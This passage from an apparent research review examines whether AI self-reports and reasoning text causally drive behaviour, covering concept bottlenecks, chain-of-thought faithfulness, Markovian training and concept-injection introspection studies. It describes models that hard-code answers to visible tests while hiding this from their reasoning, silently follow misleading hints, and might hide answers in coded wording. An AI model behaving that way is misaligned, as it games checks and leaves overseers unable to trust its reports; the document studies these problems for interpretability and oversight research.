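In DaxDucks, an experimenter could replace the agent's memory with one from another episode in which the gavagai was in a different room. Whether or not the swap changes the agent's route, an accurate report should name the room the agent goes to. The toy agent from earlier, whose decoder reads the accurate unit v while its policy follows the unreliable unit u, would fail this test because editing v would change its report but not its route.

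*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) tested the accuracy of a self-model separately from its use. A network learned to predict the effects of interventions on itself, with an average error of 0.014 on new cases, compared with 0.074 for a control model trained on scrambled pairs of intervention and effect. With the same self-model, the system made better decisions when it used the predictions to choose actions than when it ignored them and acted at random, so accuracy alone was of no benefit. The advantage over a simple memory of past interventions was small. Average regret, the shortfall from the best available choice, was 0.261 with the self-model and 0.286 with the memory.

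### Evidence from agents that kept their memory

The existing experiment closest to the missing test is in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (Wu and Xiao, 2026). Wu and Xiao trained pairs of small recurrent agents. Each agent saw a private number at the first step and had to communicate it to its partner with symbols, with a small penalty for each symbol sent. Each agent also received an echo of its own last message, and with probability 0.25 a random symbol replaced the original.

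The agents did not adopt the false version. Probes recovered the symbol the agent had meant to send with 100% accuracy, but the symbol actually transmitted with only 74.7%. When Wu and Xiao falsified an agent's echo, it became 23 percentage points more likely to speak at the next step, and the new message tended to improve the partner's accuracy. To check that the agents were responding to their own current message, they trained another group whose echo came from a different episode. In that group, falsifying the echo had almost no effect.

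An agent with an intact memory can therefore respond to an altered message without believing it. These agents compared the echo with what they remembered and corrected the error. This would count as a failure under the DaxDucks causal score, because their behaviour did not follow the altered content.

The comparison with CST is limited, however. An echo gave the agent new information about whether its message had arrived correctly, so reward favoured paying attention to it. Wu and Xiao found that the reaction weakened as corrections became less useful. In a test with no other corruption, a falsified echo at the first step increased speaking by 36 percentage points, compared with 3 points two steps later, when the partner usually knew the number already. An agent in DaxDucks has no partner to correct, and its own report gives it no new information.

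*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) gives a more hopeful result for editing, in language-model agents. It examined cases in which agents had overlooked an observation and kept acting on an outdated belief. The researchers added a correct description of the environment without removing the agent's history. Probes then indicated that the agent had adopted the correct belief, and its success rate rose. New text can therefore override an existing belief without a reset. But the added text was true and agreed with an observation already in the history, whereas a planted report in DaxDucks would usually be false and contradict what the agent had seen.

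Removing the competing information does not always make an agent use the information that remains, either. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, studied agents that reuse records of past attempts and short summaries of the lessons from them. When agents had both, damaging the records lowered performance on most tasks, while damaging the summaries usually had little effect. In a system that provided only summaries, removing them lowered performance, but replacing their content with irrelevant text or meaningless symbols made almost no difference.

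Zhao and colleagues used different systems for the two conditions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing the records. It does suggest that the training in CST was important, since taking away an agent's other information may not make it use a summary. Their symbol test is worth copying because it can show when an agent benefits from the presence of a report without using its content.

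### An experiment that would settle the question

Testing the published kinds of agent with an intact memory would not require any new training. The experimenter would save the simulator and the agent at the start of a trial, then continue from that point several times with the same random numbers. Suppose the instruction is to collect a gavagai and the agent remembers it in the green room. Five continuations would be enough:

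| Memory | Report | What the next room reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | The agent's own | Where the agent would have gone |
| Intact | "The gavagai is in the blue room." | Whether the report can redirect an agent that remembers |
| Blank | The agent's own | Whether the report contains enough to reproduce the agent's choice |
| Blank | "The gavagai is in the blue room." | Whether the published result holds |
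| Blank | "The dax is in the blue room." | Whether the agent reads the tag or only the room |

The experimenter should always plant a room other than the one the agent chose in the first continuation. An agent that ignored its report would then score 0% in the second row, which is easier to interpret than 25%. In the last row, an agent that understands the sentence should avoid the blue room, because the dax is there, while an agent that goes to whichever room the sentence mentions would enter it. The published test cannot distinguish these two agents, because its injected sentences always name the instructed tag.

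The planted report should stay in place until the agent enters an outer room. Otherwise an agent with an intact memory would write "green" again at the next step, which might undo the edit before it had any effect. A version with a single planted report would show how easily this happens.

The test should also cover different levels of confidence. Just after the agent discovers a reshuffle, its memory may assign a probability of one third to each of three rooms, so even a weak influence from the report could decide where it goes. If the agent weighs the report against its memory, it should follow edits more often as its memory becomes less certain. If it follows them only when its memory is blank, it is using the report as a backup. If it follows them even when its memory assigns a probability of 0.925 to a different room, Roy and colleagues are right that a person can check the agent by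 editing its report.

With 1,000 saved trials and about 25 steps per continuation, the whole test would take 125,000 steps per agent, or 25 ordinary episodes. The re-routed decoder should also go through all five continuations, to remove the uncertainty about how the original baselines were handled. Testing the paper's proposed solution would take more work, because it requires training new agents with t′ drawn from the whole episode.

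### Richer tasks, fewer labels and unfamiliar situations

As of December 2026, CST appears to have no published replication or extension. The evidence for it comes from one group of researchers and one task, which they designed to be easy.

Roy and colleagues also note that, because every edit comes with a reset, an agent partway through a long series of errands would forget which ones it had finished unless the new report listed them. They add that the reports cover only beliefs about the environment. Fully explaining why an agent did something might also require reporting its goals and plans, and a designer would need suitable training data for those.

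The method also depends on labels, which a simulator can provide at every step but a robot in someone's home would not have. Roy and colleagues suggest training on a mixture of labelled and unlabelled data, or building constraints into the self-model, but they tested neither. It is also unknown how reliable the reports are in situations where the decoder never had labels, which is where they expect a causal check to be most useful.

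The 2026 forum post *training models to predict and explain their in the wild* reports no known case in which training a language model to give causal self-explanations has been shown to generalise to a genuinely new task. The successes it describes were narrow, such as transfer from one hint format to another.

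## Making the report the only route to the action

An agent can ignore its report as long as its memory also leads to its actions. A stricter design closes that route by giving the policy the report in place of the memory:

π_t = h(z_t), with z_t drawn from g(m_t)

The memory can now influence the action only through the report z_t. Editing the report therefore changes the action even when the memory is intact, unless h chooses the same action for the original and edited reports. An edit also cannot work through a dormant pathway, because the agent uses the path from report to action at every step.

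If the policy sees only the report, the report has to contain everything the action depends on. For example, "The gavagai is in the green room" leaves out which way a DaxDucks agent is facing and how far away the door is. The designer can make the report longer or let the policy see the current image as well, though some information will then bypass the report. Withholding the image guarantees that the report drives the action, but the report's words could still lose their ordinary meaning.

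### Concept bottleneck models

Much of the research on this design comes from image classification. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built networks that predict a list of human-chosen concepts from an image x and then predict the answer from that list alone:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

One network graded arthritis in knee X-rays from ten concepts, such as bone spurs and joint narrowing. Another identified 200 bird species from 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the wings are black.

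Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes. In the independent scheme, f learns from the true concept labels and g learns separately. In the sequential scheme, g learns first and f then learns from its predictions. In the joint scheme, f and g train together on the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts.

| Network | X-ray grading error | Birds misidentified | Can a user edit the concepts? |
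|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% | yes |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% | yes |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% | yes |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% | no |
| Standard network with a concept decoder | 0.425 | 16.2% | no |

The network in the last row has an ordinary decoder whose gradient can change the rest of the network. It made the fewest errors on birds, but editing its concepts cannot change its answer. The bottleneck did not increase error on X-rays, where radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grade. On birds it increased error by between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points. A designer could try to remove this added error by also giving f the image, but Koh and colleagues point out that the image would then be a side channel, so a user could no longer change a single concept in isolation.

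### Information hidden in soft values

A bottleneck controls which variables reach f, but not how much information each one carries. In the sequential and joint bird networks, f receives a continuous score for each attribute instead of a yes-or-no value. Suppose a DaxDucks agent reported its belief as a decimal probability for each room. Training could turn the third decimal place into a code for the distance to the nearest wall, but a person would read 0.925 and 0.927 as the same belief.

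Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form of it by comparing the network's value for a concept, Ĉ_i, with the true value, C_i. The concept leaks if the network's value reveals more about the answer Y:

I(Ĉ_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because this helps it answer "male". Even accurate concepts can leak, and the leak is hard to notice because it does not lower performance. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) points out that a reader can then no longer treat a predicted value as the probability that the concept is present.

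Leakage grows when training puts less weight on the concepts. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) examined a toy problem with two yes-or-no concepts, where the answer is yes if either concept is present. With a concept weight of λ = 1, the score for one concept also varied with the other concept and with the answer, and with λ = 0.01 it predicted both very well. Koh and colleagues used λ = 0.01 for their joint bird network, the bottleneck that came closest to the standard network in accuracy. Leakage may explain part of that network's advantage over the other bottlenecks, though the same λ can have different effects in different tasks.

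Rounding each score to yes or no removes the spare decimals. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) regards this as an ad hoc fix. Rounding is also not enough if errors in the answer still train g, since the network can learn to give a false "yes" as a signal. Training g on the concept labels alone removes that incentive.

One way to detect leakage is to retrain the network after shuffling the concept labels among the images. The shuffled labels contain no information about the image or its class, so if the network still classifies well, it must be using information that the labels don't contain. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) used this test and found strong leakage in an earlier design whose final layer reads continuous values.

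However, a low leakage score can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured how much more the predicted concepts revealed about the answer than the true ones did. The excess was 0.052 for a standard bottleneck and 0.108 for a probabilistic one. It was only 0.002 for a design called ECBM, but that is because ECBM predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. Its concepts don't affect the answer, which is the original problem with an ordinary decoder.

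### Bottlenecks in reinforcement learning

Soft values are common in reinforcement learning too. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained networks to recognise concepts in four simple games, and then trained policies on their predictions. The predictions were at least 95% accurate for every concept except those about velocity in CartPole, a pole-balancing task, where they were at least 85% accurate. But the researchers gave the policies unrounded scores "to preserve information". The accuracy figures therefore don't measure how much other information the scores gave the policy.

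In *Prism*, Pravetz (2026) trained an ordinary agent to play Go on a 7×7 board, froze the part of its network that encodes the board, and sorted the encodings into 64 clusters. A new policy then received only the number of the current cluster, a hard bottleneck of at most 6 bits. To test whether the number mattered, Pravetz took 500 positions and replaced the cluster number in each with five others in turn. The policy chose a different move in 69.4% of the 2,500 cases.

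The restricted policy won 99.1% of games against a standard Go program, compared with 98.5% for the original agent. This is weak evidence that the bottleneck is harmless, because the opponent is easy to beat without using the board position. A second agent's encoder put every position that came up in play into the same cluster, and its policy still won 98% of games. On the Atari game Breakout, the same method produced policies that played no better than random. Pravetz concludes that the method suits only tasks whose strategic situations fall naturally into separate types.

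The clusters also have no names. Replacing the moves for cluster 16 with random ones lowered the win rate from 100% to 51.8%, which shows that the cluster matters but not what it means to a person. Repeating the clustering with a different random start produced substantially different clusters. This agent has causal faithfulness without grounding, the reverse of an ordinary decoder.

### Thought Cloning

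Sentences can describe plans that a short list of concepts would miss. Hu and Clune (2023), in *Thought Cloning*, trained an agent to write a thought at every step and then choose an action in light of it. The agent learned by imitation, without reward. Its demonstrations came from a program that solves BabyAI, a grid world of nine rooms with missions such as fetching an object or opening a door. Hu and Clune translated the program's internal plan into sentences such as "open red door to explore" and collected a million episodes. Training minimised

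L = −Σ_t [ α log P(thought_t | mission, observations, earlier thoughts) + log P(action_t | mission, observations, thought_t) ]

The second term shows that the thought is not the only route to the action, because the action network also receives the mission and the observations. The thought is still useful to the network because, early in training, the thoughts come from the solver and show which part of the plan the solver was carrying out when it acted. The re-routed decoder in DaxDucks had no such outside source. Hu and Clune gradually replaced the solver's thoughts with the agent's own. An earlier version trained only on the solver's thoughts often failed in testing, because it had not been trained to recover from a wrong thought and kept switching between bad plans.

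The trained agent nearly always announced an action, such as picking up an object, before taking it, even in missions much harder than those in training. This is a form of correlational faithfulness. Hu and Clune also halted the agent whenever its thoughts mentioned a forbidden act, such as touching a red item, and this prevented almost all violations. Halting requires only that thoughts predict actions, so it would work even if the thoughts had no effect on the actions.

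Supplying the agent with the solver's thoughts during testing gives better causal evidence. Its success rate rose to nearly perfect even on the hardest missions, so the action network was using the thoughts. But these thoughts were correct and served the mission. Testing the agent with a thought that contradicted the mission would show which of the two it follows.

### Reasoning text as a report with a bypass

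Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is a fed-back report, because the model reads it while producing the answer. The model can still read the prompt, so it can ignore the reasoning, just as the re-routed agent ignored its report.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, describe the two routes as P → C → A and P → A, where P is the prompt, C the reasoning (short for "chain of thought") and A the answer. They require three properties of faithful reasoning:

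- Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low, so the reasoning leaves little doubt about the answer.
- Completeness: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, so the prompt reveals nothing more about the answer to someone who has read the reasoning.
- Necessity: A depends causally on C, so changing the reasoning changes the answer.

Sufficiency and completeness are not enough. In DaxDucks, the memory serves as the prompt and the next room as the answer. If an ordinary decoder always reports the most likely room and the policy always goes there, the report passes both tests but fails the test of necessity.

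To measure sufficiency, Jia and colleagues had a separate model predict the answer from the reasoning. For the other two properties they calculated how strongly the answer responds to small changes in each token, meaning each word or word fragment. If g_t is the size of the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to token t, then

direct effect = Σ_(t in P) g_t / Σ_t g_t

necessity = Σ_(t in C) g_t / Σ_t g_t

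A faithful model should have a low direct effect and a high necessity score. Both measures are shares of a total, so longer reasoning could raise the necessity score just by adding terms to the sum. The team also tried hiding the prompt or the reasoning from the answer and measuring how the answer's probabilities changed.

Jia and colleagues checked the measures on difficult science questions with an added hint, keeping only cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Four other language models judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. It did in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. The sufficiency and gradient measures also ranked Qwen as more faithful, but the necessity measure based on hiding the reasoning ranked it as less faithful. With only two models to rank, an uninformative measure would get the order right half the time. Jia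 and colleagues call their measures "diagnostics rather than definitive causal tests".

### Four changes to the training update

Jia and colleagues then tried to strengthen the route through the reasoning during reinforcement learning. The model writes its reasoning and answer with the prompt in view and receives the usual reward. Only the calculation that updates its weights is different. Each change weakens the direct route from prompt to answer in that calculation:

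- The update mask stops the answer from attending to the prompt. Attention is the mechanism by which a transformer draws information from earlier tokens.
- The gradient mask leaves attention as it is, but blocks the learning signal that would strengthen the links from answer to prompt.
- CoT Gradient lets only the tokens of the reasoning contribute directly to the weight update.
- FACT disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt in a direction chosen to raise the loss, δ = ε × sign(∇_δ L), and trains the model to cope with the disturbance.

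One experiment used arithmetic problems with a hint that was correct 75% of the time. Under ordinary training, a small model increasingly followed the hint but seldom mentioned it. All four changes made mentions much more common. A mention means only that the hinted number appears in the reasoning, so it would count even if the model falsely presented the number as the result of a calculation.

A causal test is more convincing. The researchers changed the hint either in the reasoning or in the prompt, and measured the resulting shifts in the answer's probabilities, K_C and K_P:

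(|K_C| − |K_P|) / (|K_C| + |K_P|)

The result is 1 if only the reasoning matters and −1 if only the prompt does. It became increasingly negative under ordinary training but stayed near or above zero with the two masks and CoT Gradient. It improved less consistently with FACT.

In a second experiment, models had to repair faulty programs and could earn the reward by hard-coding the answers to the visible tests. They learned to do this under every training method, and passed almost all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. After ordinary training, the hard-coding was almost never visible in the reasoning, and the gradient mask did not help. The other three changes made it visible much more often, and CoT Gradient did so most consistently.

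The third experiment tested whether the effect carries over to a new situation. A model trained on mathematics without hints received wrong hints during testing. CoT Gradient left its accuracy on ordinary problems unchanged, and the model followed wrong hints about as often as one with ordinary training. When it followed one, the hint was visible in its reasoning about 90% of the time, while under ordinary training this rate declined. The two masks required too much compute to test at this scale.

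These changes make a shortcut easier to see but don't prevent the model from taking it. The model can still use the direct route whenever it runs, so any gain depends on which route training has led it to use.

### Markovian training

Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, close the direct route altogether. The model reads a question and writes a limited amount of reasoning. The program then removes the question, and the same model has to answer from the reasoning alone. "Markovian" means that the next output depends only on the current state, which here is the text. The reward compares the trained model with a frozen copy of the original:

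R = ln π(answer | C) − ln π′(answer | C′)

Here C′ is the frozen copy's own reasoning, and π′ is the probability that the copy gives to the correct answer after reading it. Because the same weights write the reasoning and read it, the gradient has two parts:

∇E[R] = E[ R × ∇ ln u(C | question) + ∇R ]

The function u gives the probability of writing C. The first part makes useful reasoning more likely, and the second improves the model's ability to answer from that reasoning.

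Memory reversion removes the information behind a report only during training, so a CST agent may stop relying on its report in normal use. A Markovian model never sees the question when it answers, in training or in use, so a test that alters its reasoning examines it under normal conditions. But it has no memory from which to recover anything its reasoning leaves out.

To measure how much hiding the question hurt performance, Viteri and colleagues trained a second model in the same way but let it see the question when answering. Both models started from Llama 3.1 8B.

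| Task | Before training | Question removed | Question visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| MMLU (many academic subjects) | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |
| SVAMP (short word problems) | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% |
| Adding 15 numbers | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |

The restriction had little effect on three of the five tasks. On GSM8K, much of the gap may come from the training algorithm, because a simpler version without the ∇R term reached 62.2% with the question removed. The 13.2-point loss on MMLU is harder to attribute to the algorithm, since none of the simpler versions did better there. The token limit is not an obvious cause either, because the model could write 150 tokens on MMLU and only 50 on ARC-Challenge, where it lost nothing.

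Viteri and colleagues also deleted or replaced parts of the reasoning. Averaged over types and amounts of damage, the Markovian model lost 25.0 points more accuracy than the other model on ARC-Challenge, 11.2 more on SVAMP and about 5 more on GSM8K. The design largely guarantees this result, because the Markovian model has only the damaged text to work from.

The addition task was an exception. Replacing 20% of the characters in the reasoning cost both models about half of their correct answers. The model that could see the question depended on its reasoning just as heavily, presumably because it cannot add 15 numbers in a single pass. Letting the model see the question does no harm when the task is too hard to solve without the written steps.

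### Hidden codes in the reasoning

Even when the question is removed, people may not be able to understand the text that replaces it. A model could work out the answer while reading the question and then hide it in its choice of words. Length limits do little to prevent this, because an answer to a four-option question needs only 2 bits, and 50 tokens from Llama 3.1's vocabulary of about 128,000 can hold up to about 850. Soft concept values can leak information in a similar way, through their decimal places.

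Markovian training uses reward to train the model both to write the text and to read it, with no labels to fix what the text means. Viteri and colleagues instead use a KL penalty to discourage the model from writing differently from the original model. They also argue that on hard problems the model cannot compute the answer in time to hide it in the text, so it does better to use the text for real reasoning.

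The main test was to give Llama's reasoning on GSM8K to three other models: Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2. As training made the reasoning more useful to Llama, it also became more useful to the other three. GPT-2 is much smaller and older and is unlikely to decode anything elaborate, so this result is good evidence against a private code. The test would also detect a simple swap of meanings, such as writing "green" for blue, because a model that had never trained with Llama would then give worse answers.

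However, the test cannot distinguish real reasoning from a plausible story that ends with the correct answer, because any reader could copy that answer. Viteri and colleagues accept this possibility and "do not claim full faithfulness", only that the text is sufficient to produce the answer. Their training examples are encouraging on this point. Before training, Llama listed the numbers to be added and gave a wrong total. Afterwards, it added them one at a time, so a person could check every step.

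### Hiding the question with an attention mask

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, keep the question in place but prevent the answer from attending to it. They first fine-tune the model on four sets of examples:

- ordinary questions with correct reasoning and answers
- the same questions with reasoning that leads to a wrong answer, which the model must then give
- questions with a misleading cue, such as a professor's supposed opinion, followed by correct reasoning and the correct answer
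- correct reasoning and answers without the question

In the last three sets, only the answer contributes to the loss, so the model learns to follow false reasoning without learning to write it. The second set trains the model to follow a planted report while the information that contradicts it is still available, which CST never trained its agents to do. When the model is in use, a mask stops every answer token from attending to any question token.

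The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The last three columns give the share of answers that changed after each replacement.

| Version | Accuracy | Reasoning replaced by dots | Reasoning replaced by an argument for another answer | Question replaced by another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.2% | 4.2% | 96.2% | 35.8% |
| Fine-tuning only | 94.6% | 7.8% | 99.4% | 23.0% |
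| Mask only | 93.4% | 61.0% | 96.8% | 1.8% |
| Both | 94.4% | 63.6% | 97.6% | 0.2% |

The original model almost always abandoned its answer when it read an argument for a different one, even though it could still see the question. It therefore came close to passing the intact-memory test that Roy and colleagues left out. But replacing its reasoning with dots changed only 4.2% of its answers, so a language model can follow a planted report even when it hardly needs its own.

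Most of the improvement came from the mask, and part of it follows from the design. When the question is hidden and the reasoning is blank, the model can see little except the answer options. Random guessing among four options would change 75% of answers. Across three models and four datasets, CASE had the highest combined faithfulness score in all 12 comparisons. Its average accuracy was 74.9%, about the same as the strongest competing methods.

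Even with the mask, the visible text is not the only route to the answer. A transformer forms an internal state at each reasoning token while it can still attend to the question, and the answer tokens can attend to those states. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, the states may contain information about the question that does not appear in the text.

Wang and colleagues' own results suggest that information about the question can reach the answer even when the question is masked. On StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions, they masked the entire question and then swapped it for another while keeping the reasoning text the same. The answer changed in 65.0% of cases. If no information about the question had reached the answer, both answers would have come from the same distribution, and with two options they would have differed at most half the time. They normally mask only 80% of the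 question on this task, because the model needs to know which statement it is judging.

They also tried deleting the question after the reasoning, as in Markovian training, and report that this was less faithful than masking. Swapping the question on ARC-Easy changed 20.2% of answers with deletion, compared with 0.2% with the mask. But the deleted question is no longer part of the model's input when it answers, so the swap cannot have caused those changes. They may come from random sampling or differences in the answer options. Deletion gives a stronger guarantee than masking that the visible text accounts for the answer.

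### Agents that follow any record

Language-model agents often keep written records of their plans, memories and constraints. Jia, a different researcher from the Jia who worked with Benton and Easley, measured whether such records control what an agent does. In each test the agent chooses one of six responses, such as option A, option B or a veto. The score is

B = P(correct new action | the decisive record changed) − P(unnecessary change | only an irrelevant cue changed)

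In the strictest test, Qwen2.5-32B chose the correct action 99.8% of the time with the decisive record and 3.7% without it. This shows that the model could use the record, but no model could have done well without the record, because the test had removed the information needed to choose correctly.

When given a record from a different event, GPT-5.4-mini followed it in 95.8% of cases and Qwen3-max in 53.3%. Jia then added a simple program that deferred the decision if the record did not belong to the current event, which reduced both rates to 3.3%. A wrong report can do more damage when it is more closely linked to an action.

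The score also helped predict which attempts at a practical task would succeed. Jia had six models find the files responsible for 300 real software problems. Adding the score to predictors such as the model's confidence raised the AUC from 0.873 to 0.935, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the six-response tests, however, the experimenters wrote the records, so those results measure how well agents follow a record, not how accurately an agent would write one about itself.

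## Whether the state causes the report: tests on language models

Causal Self-Talk and most of the bottleneck experiments test what happens when someone changes a report. A person who wants to learn about an agent from its report needs the reverse test, which changes the agent's internal state and checks whether the report changes. Researchers have run most tests of this kind on language models, which can already answer questions about themselves.

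### Two causal links

One causal link runs from the internal state to the report, and another from the report to behaviour. Suppose two DaxDucks agents both remember that the gavagai is in the green room. The "decoder agent" has an ordinary decoder and acts on its memory. The "obedient agent" always goes to the room its report names, but it writes "green" whatever its memory contains.

| Agent | Memory changed from green to blue | Report changed from green to blue |
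|---|---|---|
| Decoder agent | Report changes to "blue" | Agent still goes to the green room |
| Obedient agent | Report still names the green room | Agent goes to the blue room |

The decoder agent's state affects its report, but the report doesn't affect its behaviour. A person can therefore read the report to learn what the agent remembers, but can't redirect the agent by editing it. Editing the report does redirect the obedient agent, but a person can't learn anything about that agent's memory from the report because its state doesn't affect what it reports.

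A report explains an action only if the same state causes both the report and the action. In the earlier toy memory, the state did not cause the action.

A language model's internal state consists of activations, the numbers each layer computes for each token. The layers pass information forward through a running vector called the residual stream. An experimenter can add a chosen vector to this stream while the model reads a question and see whether the answer describes the change.

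### Concept injection

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used this method on Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey set four requirements for an introspective report. The report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state it describes. That dependence must be internal, so a model that infers its state from its own odd output does not qualify. The model must also represent the fact that it is in the state, not merely put the state into words. For example, if an experimenter stimulates units that push a model to write "love", the model could write "I am thinking about love" because of that push alone.

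Lindsey obtained a vector for a word such as "bread" by recording the activations for the prompt "Tell me about bread." and subtracting the average for other words. In a new prompt, Lindsey told the model that an experimenter might inject a "thought", and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Lindsey added the vector while the model answered. To succeed, the model had to report an injection before mentioning the concept, and then identify the concept correctly.

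Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the released models never reported one, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. Explaining the set-up also helped. When Lindsey asked only whether Opus 4.1 was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the rate of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 responses suggested that the model had recognised the injection.

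Lindsey tested whether a simpler mechanism could explain the same successes, in which the injection makes the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question and more likely to mention bread. Injections did not increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions. In another version of the prompt, the model could talk about any concept if it detected nothing, so it could mention bread without claiming an injection. It still reported injections in 18% of 50 trials.

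In another experiment, Lindsey asked the model about its own answer instead of an injection. Lindsey forced the model to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model called the word an accident. When Lindsey added the "bread" vector to the activations before the forced word, the model more often claimed that it had meant to say it, and invented a reason. Adding the vector after the forced word did not have a similar effect. The model's report about its intention therefore depended on its earlier state.

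Later experiments support a narrower conclusion. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) summarises findings that models detect an injection far more reliably than they identify its content, and that injections can shift answers towards "yes". The second finding conflicts with Lindsey's control, perhaps because the effect differs between models. Models still detect the injection when researchers remove the injected vector before asking for the report. These results suggest that a model can detect a disturbance in its activations without having access to what it represents. Similarly, an agent might tell its user that something in its memory has changed without giving the gavagai's new location.

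### Privileged access

An observer cannot infer an injected concept from the prompt. Most other facts about a model are easier to guess, so a model can describe itself correctly without using its internal state. In philosophy, privileged access is a way of knowing one's own mental states that other people do not have, such as knowing that one is hungry by feeling it.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a language model that could identify its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, after writing a sentence. A different model that read the same prompt and sentence did just as well, so identifying the temperature did not require self-knowledge.

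The usual test for privileged access is to train a target model and another model on the same data about the target. If the target then answers new questions about itself more accurately than the other model does, it may be using information the other model lacks.

A tie between the target and an outsider does not prove that the target's report is independent of its state. In DaxDucks, an outsider who saw every image and line of text that the agent received could infer the same tag locations, even though the agent would report them from memory. The outsider may also be a better model, which can hide an advantage that the target has.

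### Training models to explain their own computations

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to answer three kinds of question about a fixed target model: what a direction in its activations represents, how replacing an activation changes its output, and how removing a hint changes its answer. Interpretability methods and direct experiments supplied the correct answers for training.

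For the first task, the researchers gave each explainer the vector it had to describe as input. They scored each description by the correlation, multiplied by 100, between the vector's true activity and the activity predicted from the description. On activations from ordinary text, a copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.7 when explaining that same model. Qwen3-8B scored 21.1, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored at most 33.8.

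However, the older Llama-3-8B scored 49.3, almost the same as the target itself. The advantage therefore seems to come from similar internal representations, which make the vector easier to interpret, and not from being the identical model. For an agent designer, this means a copy of the agent may make a better decoder than a larger, unrelated network. A copy of the target also needed less training data. With 0.8% of the data, the Llama explainer reached 71% of its final performance at describing directions, while Qwen reached 35% of its own.

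The other two tasks required the explainer to predict both whether the output would change and what it would become. The table gives the share of cases where it got both right.

| Question | Target model | Explained by itself | Explained by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of replacing an activation | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Effect of replacing an activation | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 41.7% |
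| Effect of removing a hint | Qwen3-8B | 62.7% | 14.6% |
| Effect of removing a hint | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.2% | 33.1% |

Qwen and Llama each predicted the effects of replacing their own activations better than the other model did. Even when Li and colleagues withheld the activation from the models, Qwen scored 59.9% on itself and Llama 45.2%. Each model kept at least half of its advantage over the other, so that part of the advantage cannot have come from reading the activation supplied in the question.

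On the hint task, Qwen explained Llama better than Llama explained itself. Li and colleagues still count the task as evidence of privileged access because each explainer did better on itself than on the other model. That comparison also depends on which model is easier to predict, so it is weaker evidence than comparing two explainers on the same model.

### Learning to predict one's own behaviour

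Reinforcement learning can also reward a model directly for describing itself. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked models questions such as whether a change to the prompt would alter their answer, then ran both versions of the prompt to check.

A short misleading statement in a school mathematics problem changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in 9 of 10 runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all 10, though both models had predicted that their answers would stay the same.

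Accuracy alone can be a poor measure here. If edits change a model's answer only 5% of the time, the model can score 95% by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore measured improvement over a predictor that uses only how often each outcome occurs, without any information about the specific example.

The researchers trained three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, on a mixture of question types. A correct answer to a yes-or-no question earned a reward of 1, and a response in the required format earned another 0.5. All three models improved on questions from sources excluded from training. Reinforcement learning on a single question type also helped with some other types, whereas supervised training on the same data did not transfer reliably.

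These gains did not consistently depend on privileged access. Qwen could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could, though Qwen and GPT-OSS had an advantage in predicting their own behaviour on one type of question. The reward explains this inconsistency because it favours any method that gives the right answer, including general knowledge of how language models behave, just as an ordinary decoder's training favours any information that predicts the label.

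*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for behaviour found in ordinary conversations. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a computer function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. They collected thousands of such experiments and trained models to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour.

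The training carried over to questions about planted hints, even though it had included none, so it transferred further than earlier training for self-explanation. On new cases from ordinary conversations and automated safety tests, the trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which only read the same transcripts.

They also tested directly for privileged access by training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on data about themselves and about each other. After training, each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The training made reports more useful for predicting behaviour, but these results give no reason to think the models used their internal states to produce them.

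### Reports that track a model as it changes

A changing model provides a stronger test, because a report based only on old training labels will become outdated. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B to report how its answer would change if someone removed a cue from the prompt. The labels described the original model's behaviour and never changed. Training minimised the average of

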